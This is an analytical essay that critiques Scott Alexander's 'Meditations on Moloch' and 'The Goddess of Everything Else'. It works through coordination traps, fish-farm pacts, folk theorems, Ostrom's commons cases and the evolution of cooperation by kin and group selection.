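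The most serious problem with Alexander's solution is one he described himself when he wrote about Stalin. Midway through the essay, he treats tyranny and discoordination as a trade-off with no good answer. By the end, he has chosen the most complete central power conceivable, which no one could overthrow or leave. It has the same power as the machine that makes paper clips and differs only in its goal, so he relies on its sharing human values to make it safe. He does not say whose values it would share or who would check.

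Suppose a future under a good gardener has a value of 1, a future under a bad one 0, and a future with no gardener v. If an attempt to build a good gardener succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p, so it is the better choice only when p is greater than v. Alexander believed that competition would destroy everything, so for him v was close to 0 and even a small chance of success justified the risk. For someone who puts v at 0.5, p would have to be above 0.5. If a bad gardener could be worse than an empty universe, p would have to be higher still.

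## 2014 to 2016: are the essay's fourteen traps one kind of game?

Much of Alexander's case for a gardener rests on his fourteen examples. If they are all the same trap, one remedy might work for all of them, and it makes sense to look for a power big enough to apply it everywhere. In his reply of December 2015, Artir doubted that they were the same. He found several different problems grouped under Moloch's name: people who don't know of a better option, people who choose badly, bad incentives, and flaws in human biology. He also pointed out that the essay's general principle, in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead, does not fit the first two examples on the list. Two prisoners who betray each other, for instance, get longer sentences, but they have not given up art or leisure to win a competition.

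The table sorts the fourteen traps by the game or process that produces them. A contest here means a competition for a limited prize in which the losers' effort is wasted.

| Example | Game or process | Where it settles | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two prisoners | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | A penalty for defecting, or repeated play |
| 2. Dollar auction | Contest in which the runner-up also pays | Several equilibria; in one, a single committed bidder has no rivals | Staying out, or an early binding bid |
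| 3. Fish farms | Prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players | All pollute | An enforceable pact, or a regulator |
| 4. Rats on an island | Selection | No artists, population at its ceiling | Removing the survival cost of art |
| 5. Sweatshops | Prisoner's dilemma among firms, plus selection through bankruptcy | The lowest wages that still attract workers | Labour standards that bind every firm |
| 6. Two-income families | Contest for rank | Two incomes each, same houses | More good schools, or a limit on bidding |
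| 7. Agriculture | Selection between societies | Farmers almost everywhere | Peace between societies, or protected land for foragers |
| 8. Arms races | Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game, depending on what states want | All armed | A treaty with penalties, or inspections |
| 9. Cancer | Selection among cells | Nowhere: the tumour dies with the body | An immune system, or treatment |
| 10. Tax cuts to lure firms | Prisoner's dilemma among governments | Low taxes and weak rules | A common minimum |
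| 11. Education | Contest to signal ability | Employers demand degrees, so students collect them | Cheaper proof of ability |
| 12. Science | Coordination game | Lax methods everywhere | A common date for switching |
| 13. Corporate welfare | Competition for donors, some of whom want the result | Subsidies continue | Limits on donations, or publicity |
| 14. Congress | Prisoner's dilemma among districts | Each member serves the home district | Rules that bind all members at once |

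Science looks like a prisoner's dilemma but is closer to a coordination game, because Alexander wrote that researchers would adopt better statistics once everyone else had. Journals therefore need to agree on a date for the change more than they need to enforce it. An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each state would attack a disarmed neighbour, and a coordination game if states arm only out of fear, in which case inspections may be enough to reassure them. Artir thought the world was moving towards the peaceful equilibrium, and mentioned shrinking nuclear stockpiles and the safety of Canada and Mexico beside a country they could never fight off. That trend did not last, and world military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

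Artir was right about corporate welfare. Alexander had written that nobody favours it on principle, but the companies that receive it and their employees favour it. There is no outcome that everyone would prefer, because some people gain at the expense of others who aren't paying attention.

In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. So she raises, and her rival is then in the same position. Alexander says this can make someone pay $10 for a dollar. Artir answered that one person who explains the rules can stop the game, and that a clever bidder could open with one cent and sign a contract to outbid anybody. Both solutions work before the bidding starts, but once two people have bid, each can understand the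 game perfectly and still have a reason to raise.

### The lake

Alexander first told the story of the fish farms in a critique of libertarianism that he later republished as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). In *Meditations on Moloch* he called it perhaps the core of his objection to libertarianism. A thousand companies each run a farm on one lake and earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, including its own. If they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month.

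Let k be the number of farms that filter. The other 1,000 − k pollute, so every farm takes in 1,000 − (1,000 − k) = k dollars. A polluter keeps all k dollars, and a filterer keeps k − 300.

| Farms filtering (k) | A polluter earns | A filterer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (none) | $700 |
| 999 | $999 | $699 |
| 600 | $600 | $300 |
| 300 | $300 | $0 |
| 0 | $0 | (none) |

Suppose one of the k filterers disconnects. She was earning k − 300. Now k − 1 farms filter, and as a polluter she earns k − 1. She gains (k − 1) − (k − 300) = $299, the price of the filter less the dollar of damage she does to herself. This gain doesn't depend on how many of her neighbours filter, so universal pollution is the only equilibrium in any single month. Each filter costs its owner $299 but adds $700 to the farms' combined profit. Universal pollution is therefore also the worst outcome, because the combined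 profit is 700k, which is zero when nobody filters.

Once more than 300 farmers filter, each filterer does better than if everyone polluted. With 301 filterers, each makes a profit of $1, while each polluter makes $301. This gives some support to Artir's belief that Alexander's gloom depends on assuming people are completely selfish. Artir cited an experiment by the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange, in which 56 per cent of inmates in a German women's prison cooperated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent of students. If the fish farmers were like the inmates, 560 of them would filter and earn $260 each. But the other 440 would earn $560 each, and the filterers would know it. In Alexander's story, the lake is ruined because a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter and gets rich, and the others copy him until they are all poorer than when they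 started.

Steve then proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs it except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Alexander concludes that the most profitable course is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to use a filter.

Artir's conditional contract, which binds nobody until all 1,000 farms have signed, avoids this. The court's fine for breaking it has to exceed $299 a month. A farm deciding whether to sign then faces these payoffs:

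| | All 999 others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This farm signs | $700 | $0 |
| This farm refuses | $0 | $0 |

Signing is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better, so game theorists call it weakly dominant. Mike no longer gains by staying out, because the contract would then bind nobody and he would go back to earning nothing. Alexander's pact failed because it bound the signers whether or not Mike signed.

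In Alexander's defence, the *FAQ* had already objected that a single holdout in a town of thousands could wreck a contract that needs everyone's consent. Artir considered a holdout who demands a payment P from each of the others before he will sign. He would earn $700 + 999P and each of them would earn $700 − P, so the total would still be $700,000 and only its distribution would change. That is correct, but P could be almost $700, which would give one farmer nearly the whole income of the lake. If all thousand farmers can work this out, they may all hold out. The pact could also fail by mistake. If each farm independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all 1,000 sign is only 37 per cent. The pact could take effect at 990 signatures instead, but then any farm that expects 990 others to sign gains $299 by refusing.

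One way out is to let a large majority bind everyone else. Alexander would call this a government. The *FAQ* describes a town whose residents must join an association, obey its votes and pay its dues, and finds no difference between it and an ordinary town with a council. Artir preferred the word "governance", by which he meant rules with a narrow purpose and no claim to general authority. The distinction hardly matters for the fish, but it matters a great deal to the argument for a gardener, because a board that can fine people for disconnecting filters has far less power than a ruler of the universe.

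A working pact can also hurt people outside it. The fish farmers could use the same kind of contract to fix the price of fish. They would escape the trap of undercutting one another, but their customers would pay more. Artir defended some cartels as a form of cooperation, and some may be harmless, but a god's-eye view of the lake has to include the customers' interests.

### Commons without a king

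The *FAQ* denies that fishermen restrain themselves voluntarily, and its main evidence is the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland. The cod are a poor example. Canada took control of most of those waters in 1977, and its government set a quota every year after that. Its scientists overestimated the number of fish, and ministers hesitated to make deep cuts. By the time they closed the fishery in 1992, which put some 30,000 people out of work, the cod were nearly gone. Alexander is right that stricter quotas could have saved them, but the fishery already had a government with the power to set those quotas.

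Ostrom's evidence includes fishermen who managed without one. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred of them used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed all the places where a net could go without blocking the next one. Each September they drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. They needed no inspectors, because the fisherman whose turn it was would arrive in the morning and find anyone who had taken his place.

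Ostrom did not claim that this would work everywhere. In *Governing the Commons* she compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. People know who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most people bound by them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeat offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government lets the users organise, and large systems are made up of smaller ones, each with its own rules. Along the same coast, at Bodrum, trawlers, small boats and tourist charter boats competed for the same fish, and no such arrangement held.

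Her cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so a lake with 1,000 farms is not too large. The lake also has a clear boundary and a fixed list of users. A hidden pipe would be harder to spot than a boat in the wrong place, but the farmers could pay someone to test the water. On this evidence, the farmers in Alexander's central example might well solve the problem themselves.

It would still take some force. Ostrom also described Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, where local fishermen treated a stretch of sea as their own and drove outsiders away. A reader of Artir's blog pointed out that this is coercion. In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran a laboratory version of the problem. Groups that could not talk or fine one another earned about a fifth of what was possible, while groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths, even after paying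 for the fines.

These conditions are much harder to meet between states. Artir thought the race to cut taxes and regulations was mostly imaginary, since otherwise the whole world would look like Hong Kong, and he cited studies that found no such race in pollution standards. Corporate taxes fit Alexander's account better. The average rate fell from around 40 per cent in 1980 to below 25 per cent by 2020. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent, which is the remedy for this kind of game. But no court could have fined the United States for refusing, and four years later the Group of Seven agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main charges.

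### Punishing people who don't punish

Fines also raise the question of why anyone would punish people who fail to cooperate, when the punisher bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who do both. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, suggest that many people are disposed to punish those who break a useful norm, even when they lose by it, and cite the experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner as part of their evidence. Another answer is to punish people who don't punish, but this can make almost any rule stick, useful or not, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992).

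Before giving his fourteen examples, Alexander imagined a country with such a rule. All citizens must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone disobeys, speaks against the rule or fails to enforce it, all the others must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates this, including the leaders. But anyone who expects the others to obey will also obey, and will help kill dissenters, because eight hours of shocks a day are better than death.

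The mathematics behind this is the folk theorem of repeated games, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players repeat a game forever and care enough about later rounds, almost any average result can be a Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of outcomes in the basic game would produce it, and it must give each player more than she could secure if all the others did their worst to her.

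In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it qualifies. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for ever. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting gives 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The fish farmers could use the same threat. A farmer who disconnected would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month, so the threat would deter anyone whose δ is above about 0.3. But relying on it is dangerous because an accidental breakdown could trigger it. If each filter has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in a given month, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and the farmers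 would then respond by ruining the lake.

The theorem allows bad outcomes as readily as good ones, as Jessica Taylor's dialogue *Hell Is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) shows. A hundred caged prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials. All of them would be happiest at 30, yet every dial is set to 99. Their rule is to choose 99 unless someone went below the agreed number in the last round, in which case they all choose 100. A prisoner who turns her dial to 30 lowers the temperature to 98.31, which is 0.69 of a degree cooler. In the next round it rises to 100, a degree hotter than if she had followed the rule. If she keeps her dial at 30 for good, the others stay at 100 and the temperature stays at 99.3, which is still worse than 99.

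Many readers found this absurd and asked why anyone would punish a person for cooling the room. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post, replied that the theorem shows only that such equilibria exist, not which one people will reach. In this post's version the prisoners punish forever, and a commenter objected that they would have no reason to carry out the threat. The objection is correct for that version, because once everyone else has settled on 100 for good, each prisoner can cool the room by 0.7 of a degree by turning down her own dial. It does not apply to Taylor's rule, under which the punishment lasts one round and starts again if anyone fails to join in. A prisoner who doesn't join in cools the room by 0.7 of a degree now, but makes the next round a whole degree hotter than it would have been.

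Even so, Taylor's hell is fragile. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30, the temperature is 98.6 even when the other 98 set theirs to 100, and both are better off than before. A less extreme hell is harder to leave. If the agreed temperature is 80, it takes 29 deserters to make themselves better off, and if it is 60, it takes 58. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* makes this point. Another reader simulated agents that chose between always playing 30, always playing 100, playing at random and following a version of the hell rule, and that switched more often to whatever had worked well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30. However, the agents began with random strategies, so the simulation shows that they are unlikely to fall into this hell, but not how quickly they would get out.

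Alexander's country is more stable than Taylor's prison because its citizens can punish only those who rebel. Two citizens who rebel die, whereas two prisoners who rebel make the room cooler. Unlike the fish farmers, the citizens also have a way out, because universal refusal is an equilibrium too. If nobody obeys or enforces the rule, no single person gains by going back to it. To get there, the citizens need to know that the others would refuse and that the others know the same about them, but they don't need a king or a court.

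Artir imagined how this might start. Someone tells his family over dinner that the system is nonsense. They are supposed to kill him, but he doesn't expect them to, and they agree with him. They talk to trusted friends, who talk to theirs, and eventually nobody enforces the rule. This could happen, but the first few conversations would be very dangerous. If each of four relatives has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, he has a 19 per cent chance of being reported and killed. Artir thought that extreme regimes survive mainly because people who have heard nothing else believe in them, and he doubted that fear alone could keep one stable.

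The economist Timur Kuran gives a reason to take Alexander's country more seriously. He studied what he called preference falsification, which means publicly expressing an opinion one doesn't privately hold. "Now Out of Never" (1991), his article on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, describes a society of ten people, each of whom will join the opposition once a certain percentage of the population has joined. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person at 0 protests, which brings the opposition to 10 per cent, and nobody follows. If one of the thresholds of 20 were 10 instead, that person would join and bring the opposition to 20 per cent, which would bring in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten were in open opposition. The day before the protest, an observer would have seen almost no difference between the two societies. A regime can therefore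 fall within weeks after decades in which people hated it without knowing how many others did.

Public promises can achieve the same result more safely. Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet often disliked doing it, but a girl with natural feet was hard to marry off. The political scientist Gerry Mackie describes how reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each pledge made the next one easier to make. In one county south of Beijing, the practice went from nearly universal to practically extinct between 1899 and 1919. In fairness to Alexander, people had followed it for about a thousand years, so a way out can exist for a very long time before anyone finds it.

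### The rats

Nobody on the island of rats has to be afraid of anyone. Suppose that the artists' chance of surviving to breed is 5 per cent lower than the foragers', and that young rats take after their parents. The ratio of artists to foragers then shrinks by a factor of 0.95 in each generation. If 99 per cent of the rats are artists at the start, the ratio is 99 to 1, and after t generations it is 99 × 0.95^t. It reaches 1 to 99 when

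t = ln(99 × 99) / −ln(0.95) ≈ 179.

At three generations a year, that takes about sixty years. If art lowered survival by only 1 per cent, it would take about 914 generations, or three centuries. If art did not affect survival, the ratio would change only by chance.

A pact would not change this calculation. Pacts work by changing what players have reason to do, and no rat here is deciding to give up art. All the artists could swear to paint until they died, keep their word, and still die out as a group. Only something that changes the rate of survival can help, such as a common store that feeds the artists well enough to cancel the 5 per cent.

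Artir suggested two such arrangements. The rats could agree to limit their consumption and punish those who took too much, or they could divide the island into private plots, where an owner could have few offspring and live well. He said this would work as long as the rats respected one another's rights. But in this model respect for rights passes from parent to child just as the love of art does, and a rat that ignores the boundaries gets more to eat. Punishing trespassers takes time away from foraging, so the rats would face the same difficulty that Henrich and Boyd described. Some species do defend territories, so the arrangement is possible, but the benefits of defence have to outweigh the time and effort it takes.

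He was more convincing when he said that Alexander had mixed up Malthus's argument about population with selection. Selection can shrink the artists' share of the population without any scarcity. On an island with plenty of room, artists might leave 1.9 surviving young each and foragers 2. The artists' share would fall exactly as fast as before, but their number would nearly double each generation, and they would die out only if scarcity limited the total population.

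This distinction also helps with agriculture. Alexander calls it a classic Malthusian trap: farmers may have lived worse than foragers, but there were more of them, and they took the land. The historian Bret Devereaux supports the part about selection in his post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), noting that farming peoples displaced less densely populated societies, often violently. But he adds that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, so the Malthusian long run is "so long that it almost doesn’t matter". In particular regions, growing populations did press on the food supply. Artir blamed the whole episode on ignorance about diet and a taste for war. But better knowledge of diet would have made the farmers healthier, and they would still have outnumbered the foragers.

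He objects to the cancer example because a cell does not choose to defect. A copying error makes it divide, and if it could reason, it would see that killing the body kills the cell too. He is right, but without foresight to stop them, the cells that divide faster still leave more cells until the body dies.

People do have foresight, and this is Artir's best argument against treating capitalism as a kind of evolution. A firm can copy a rival's good idea without waiting for descendants that have it, and people who see a meteorite coming can act, which evolution cannot do. Alexander's sweatshop owner has foresight too, and knows what is happening to his workers. He will go bankrupt if he alone raises wages, but he can vote for a labour law or join the other owners in asking for one. Unlike the rats, people can often turn selection into a game, which has remedies such as these.

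### How far competition pushes

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to the essay on LessWrong within days of its publication. He wanted to start a research project on Moloch under a more respectable name, and suggested "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". He mainly questioned whether competition for one thing has to destroy everything else.

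He used elections as his example, where the result depends on whether appearance can fully replace substance. Suppose a party has ten units of effort to divide between the two. If its votes equal twice its appearance plus its substance, it will put all ten units into appearance. If they equal its appearance multiplied by its substance, putting all ten into appearance would win no votes, and the best division is five and five. In this second case, every party will keep half its effort for substance however fierce the competition is.

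Armstrong also expected better information to help, because a story about poisonous coffee is easy to publicise and progress in nutrition science would make such cases easier to detect. Commenters answered that companies also compete over information. They mentioned American laws against filming inside livestock farms, for which the food industry had lobbied, and British libel law, which can make it expensive to criticise a product. Alexander could add that technology may change the formula, as his coffee-picking robot does.

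Armstrong thought that even Hanson's world of uploads might need only a small correction. If people could build unconscious workers from copied pieces of minds without harming anyone, humans could own those workers. This would take some coordination, but much less than ruling the universe.

One commenter objected that political parties have more leeway than whole societies do, because a society can fall to a more ruthless neighbour. Alexander had raised a similar objection to the walled garden. The reply in the thread was that a ruthlessly efficient society would also have to be highly coordinated. Its soldiers would have to trust one another and its officials would have to not steal, so competition between societies would reward some kinds of cooperation within them.

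## August 2015: "The Goddess of Everything Else" and the evolution of cooperation

A year after the essay, Alexander published *The Goddess of Everything Else*, a creation myth built on the idea that competition between groups rewards cooperation within them. In the myth, evil creates living things, and good can only turn what evil has made to other uses. Alexander opens with this contrast to Tolkien, whose dark lord Morgoth cannot create life and so twists Elves into Orcs. Alexander thinks Tolkien had it backwards. Evil is the Goddess of Cancer, who has a crab's claws and gives a single command. Her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, wears a dress of peacock feathers, which suits her because peacocks' tails evolved through competition for mates.

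Competition to multiply does not always produce complexity or variety. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, let it multiply for several minutes, and moved a drop into a fresh tube. They repeated this, and the strands that copied fastest came to dominate. After 74 transfers the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length, because short strands take less time to copy and survival in the tube did not require the rest. Life outside the laboratory grew more varied partly because there are many ways to survive there, and the drive to multiply, which the Goddess of Cancer represents, can hardly account for those.

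### Three bargains and a victory

The Goddess of Cancer commands the single cells on the mudflats to "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER", and they begin to devour one another. Her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, climbs onto a rock and sings to them of flowers, oaks, tigers and dolphins. The cells long for all of it, but they reply that they belong to their maker and that this goddess's words "have no power to move us". She tells them they need not disobey, because multiplication itself will lead to her service if they pursue it with devotion. The cells then join together, one becoming an eye and another a neuron. The new bodies fly to empty islands, where they come to outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp.

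The Goddess of Cancer retaliates by raising her left claw and speaking to the cells inside the bodies. Many of them divide without limit and form tumours, though others resist. She then raises her right claw and speaks to the bodies themselves, which hunt whole species to extinction.

In the next round the animals hear about beehives, anthills, families and friendship. They object that they are individuals now and that their mother, the Goddess of Cancer, will allow no further change. The Goddess of Everything Else praises their loyalty and promises that every meal they kill and every child they sire will bind them more closely to their mother. Packs, schools, hives and human villages form. With her left claw, the Goddess of Cancer then produces thieves who rob the common store and lions that hang back during the hunt but eat the meat. With her right claw, she produces wars in which the winners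 enslave the losers' women and children and absorb them. She then begins to think that tribes may not be so bad.

She next shows humans science, music, illuminated manuscripts and cities where no one goes hungry. They raise the story's best objection, a multipolar trap in which anyone who turns swords into ploughshares will look weak and be killed by his neighbours. The goddess answers that chieftains who pursue her vision will find their empires larger and their treasuries fuller. The tribes unite for trade and protection, and build cathedrals, steamships, democracies and stock markets. The Goddess of Cancer's left claw brings riots, pogroms, coups and civil wars, and her right claw brings nuclear missiles. Builders, scientists and even artists climb out of the rubble and return to work.

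Finally, the goddess sits on a park bench and tells children about a galaxy full of conscious beings, every one different, whose bodies and brains are free of Darwinian restrictions. They begin the usual excuse, but this time she offers no bargain. She says she has been chiselling at her sister's power through long generations of suffering, and that nothing is left of the nature her sister gave them. The people leave Earth and spread over countless stars.

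### Where the love came from

In Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, the dialogue that Alexander's headnote recommends, one speaker marvels that evolution produced love and the other explains how it did. Mothers love their children because the children carry their genes. They also love adopted children, because people don't calculate how many genes they will leave. They act on feelings that usually went with leaving more genes among their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Friendship with strangers makes sense where people meet repeatedly in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and a person with devoted friends is more formidable than one with fair-weather allies. Explaining Gandhi takes longer and involves a species that argues about what the group should do, inborn feelings of fairness and empathy, and a liking for simple rules, which together can lead someone to "You should not hurt people"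 with no exceptions.

The phrase that matters most for Alexander's story comes late in the dialogue, which says that when evolution produced minds, its one criterion "shattered into a thousand values". A brain that wanted only to spread its genes would have been hard to evolve, so people got separate desires for food, company, beauty and justice, which can conflict with reproduction. "Everything Else" is a good name for these desires.

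The story also departs from the dialogue in two ways. First, Alexander's goddess steers evolution towards love. Yudkowsky's explainer rejects the idea that a shadowy figure did this, because the figure would have needed to get its own liking for love from somewhere. Second, every creature in the story, even the amoeba, already longs for beauty, and only obedience holds it back. Yudkowsky denied that beauty would move every possible mind. He thought the longing itself had to evolve, and that it did so in creatures like us because of the particular lives our ancestors led.

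### What cells and bees had to settle

The first two rounds have a scientific counterpart in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Their transitions include the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, of single cells into animals and plants, and of solitary insects into colonies. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* gives the usual test, which is that things that could reproduce independently before the transition can no longer do so after it. A liver cell, for example, cannot reproduce independently of the animal's body. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* adds that simpler forms continue to exist alongside the new ones.

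The cells of the first animals probably had no conflict to resolve, unlike the warring cells that make peace in Alexander's story. Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that lasting multicellular life began when the daughters of a single cell stayed attached after it divided. They were clones, so a cell that gave up reproducing lost nothing genetically if its sisters reproduced instead.

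The general principle is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping others spreads when

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. Between clones r is 1, so any help will spread if b is greater than c. For a young insect that stays at home to raise siblings, Bourke multiplies the number of young on each side by her relatedness to them. Suppose she could raise either three extra siblings or two offspring of her own. Her relatedness to her offspring is 0.5, so the two count for 1. If the siblings are full siblings, her relatedness to them also averages 0.5, so the three count for 1.5 and selection favors staying home. If they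 are half-siblings, her relatedness to them is 0.25, so they count for only 0.75 and selection favors having her own offspring.

Real insect colonies are more quarrelsome than the story's golden hive and cosy anthill, because their members are related but not genetically identical. An insect that gains nothing by leaving home may still have reason to disagree with her relatives about who becomes queen. A larva that develops into a worker lets another larva become queen, and so gives up children of her own (relatedness 0.5) for nieces and nephews (0.25 or 0.375). A worker that replaces her mother as queen loses nothing genetically, but her sisters do. Bourke's examples of the resulting conflicts include fighting, egg-eating, and workers killing their own queen.

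Colonies hold together partly through policing. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, but the other workers have a relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons and only about 0.125 to a half-sister's sons. They eat the eggs their half-sisters lay, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

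Biologists disagree about how much such conflict mattered at the start. Jacobus Boomsma holds that it mattered very little, because colonies with permanent workers began with a queen who had one mate for life, so helpers gained as much genetically from raising siblings as from raising offspring. Bourke agrees about the single mate but thinks the chance of replacing the queen would have kept some workers from becoming sterile until colonies grew large. If Boomsma is right, the cooperation that the goddess brings about depended more on lifelong monogamy than on bargaining. In his account, open societies, whose members can mate with outsiders and return, never become superorganisms, so the story's wolf pack and hippo herd could not develop into anything like a body.

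Human society is a doubtful case too. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed it as the last of their eight transitions because of language, but *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the objection that it fails the test because people have not merged into a larger individual. They still have their own children. In the third round of the story, people therefore have to cooperate without the shared fate that keeps most cells cooperating.

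### Two groups of a hundred

Cooperation can spread among individuals who are not clones, even when defectors have more offspring than cooperators in every group. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each individual has 1 offspring plus twice the fraction of cooperators in its group, and defectors have an extra 0.2 because they skip the work of cooperating. Offspring resemble their parents.

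| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.84 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 208 of 264 | 28 of 156 | 236 of 420 |
| Their share | 78.8% | 17.9% | 56.2% |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A grows faster and most cooperators live there. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Biologists who study multilevel selection divide an individual's success in the same way, into two parts that *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* calls within-collective and between-collective. Price's equation, applied to groups, gives the size of each part. The faster growth of the more cooperative group adds 7.7 percentage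 points to cooperators' overall share, and the advantage of defectors within the groups subtracts 1.5.

The claws in the story closely follow this division. The left claw always turns members against their group, and the right sets groups against one another. The Goddess of Cancer uses both as weapons, but the right claw helps her sister, because rivalry between groups makes cooperation within them advantageous.

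Cooperators gain only temporarily if the groups stay as they are. Their overall share climbs to about 70 per cent after six generations. By then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where defectors have been gaining all along, and by the seventeenth generation cooperators are a minority again. Mixing everyone at random would be worse for cooperators. Every new group of 100 would have about 56 per cent cooperators, so no group would grow much faster than another, and the defectors' extra 0.2 would increase their share of the population.

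The groups have to break up and re-form so that cooperators keep ending up together. At the start, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68 per cent cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32 per cent. This difference of 0.36 gives the cooperator 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 more offspring, and she gives up 0.2 by cooperating. She comes out ahead as long as the difference is above 0.1. This is Hamilton's rule again, with the difference as r, 2 as b and 0.2 as c, which is why many biologists regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of doing the same calculation. In random groups of 100 the difference is only 0.01, and it exists only because each cooperator is counted as a member of her own group.

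Relatives can keep the difference high by staying together, and people can do it by choosing their partners or throwing out cheats. Founding each group from very few individuals works even better. When a group grows from a single founder whose offspring are exact copies, as an animal body grows from one cell, the difference is 1 because every cooperator lives only among cooperators.

Two breeding experiments show that group selection can produce either the kind of cooperation the goddess favours or more cannibalism. Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death. The geneticist William Muir bred hens by the output of the whole cage instead of choosing the best layer in each. In a few generations, yearly mortality fell from 68 to about 9 per cent, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly founded new colonies of flour beetles from the colonies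 with the fewest adults. The number of adults fell, in part because the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and young.

### Kind to whom?

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles examined how war could play a part in the evolution of cooperation in a 2007 article in *Science*, "The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War". Their simulated people inherited two traits, which made them either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists helped their own group at some loss to themselves, and hostile people lost the gains from dealing with outsiders. People who were both altruistic and hostile did the fighting. Groups with more fighters tended to win wars, and the winners' descendants replaced the losers.

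In Choi and Bowles's simulations, altruism and hostility to outsiders could spread together, but neither could spread alone under the conditions they thought likely for early humans. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, most people were altruists who hated outsiders, and war was common. In the other, most were selfish but tolerant, and groups traded in peace. People who were kind to everybody, like those described in the third round of the story, stayed rare.

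A simulation cannot show that this happened. The importance of this process depends on how often early people fought, and the evidence on that conflicts. Bowles estimated in 2009 that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths among foragers. In 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that more than half had a single killer, usually with a personal motive. If war was rare, kinship, reputation and the choice of partners explain more of human kindness.

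If war did produce cooperation within groups, that cooperation spread because it helped them compete with other groups, but people can also use it for other purposes. The adoptive mother in Yudkowsky's example acts on a feeling that evolved for other reasons, and the feeling that makes soldiers loyal to their comrades can also lead nurses to care for strangers. Groups can also compete peacefully by copying a neighbour's laws or attracting its migrants, and both sides can gain from trade. The goddess's promise to the chieftains is less reliable, because wealth often wins wars but not always. Song China was probably the richest state of its time, and the Mongols had conquered it by 1279.

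### Free of Darwin?

The story's ending goes further than any of this supports. A comfortable life does not stop selection. In 2010 Stephen Byars and colleagues reported on women from Framingham, a Massachusetts town where doctors had tracked residents' health since 1948. Women who were slightly shorter and stouter, or who reached menopause later, had more children on average, and these traits were partly heritable.

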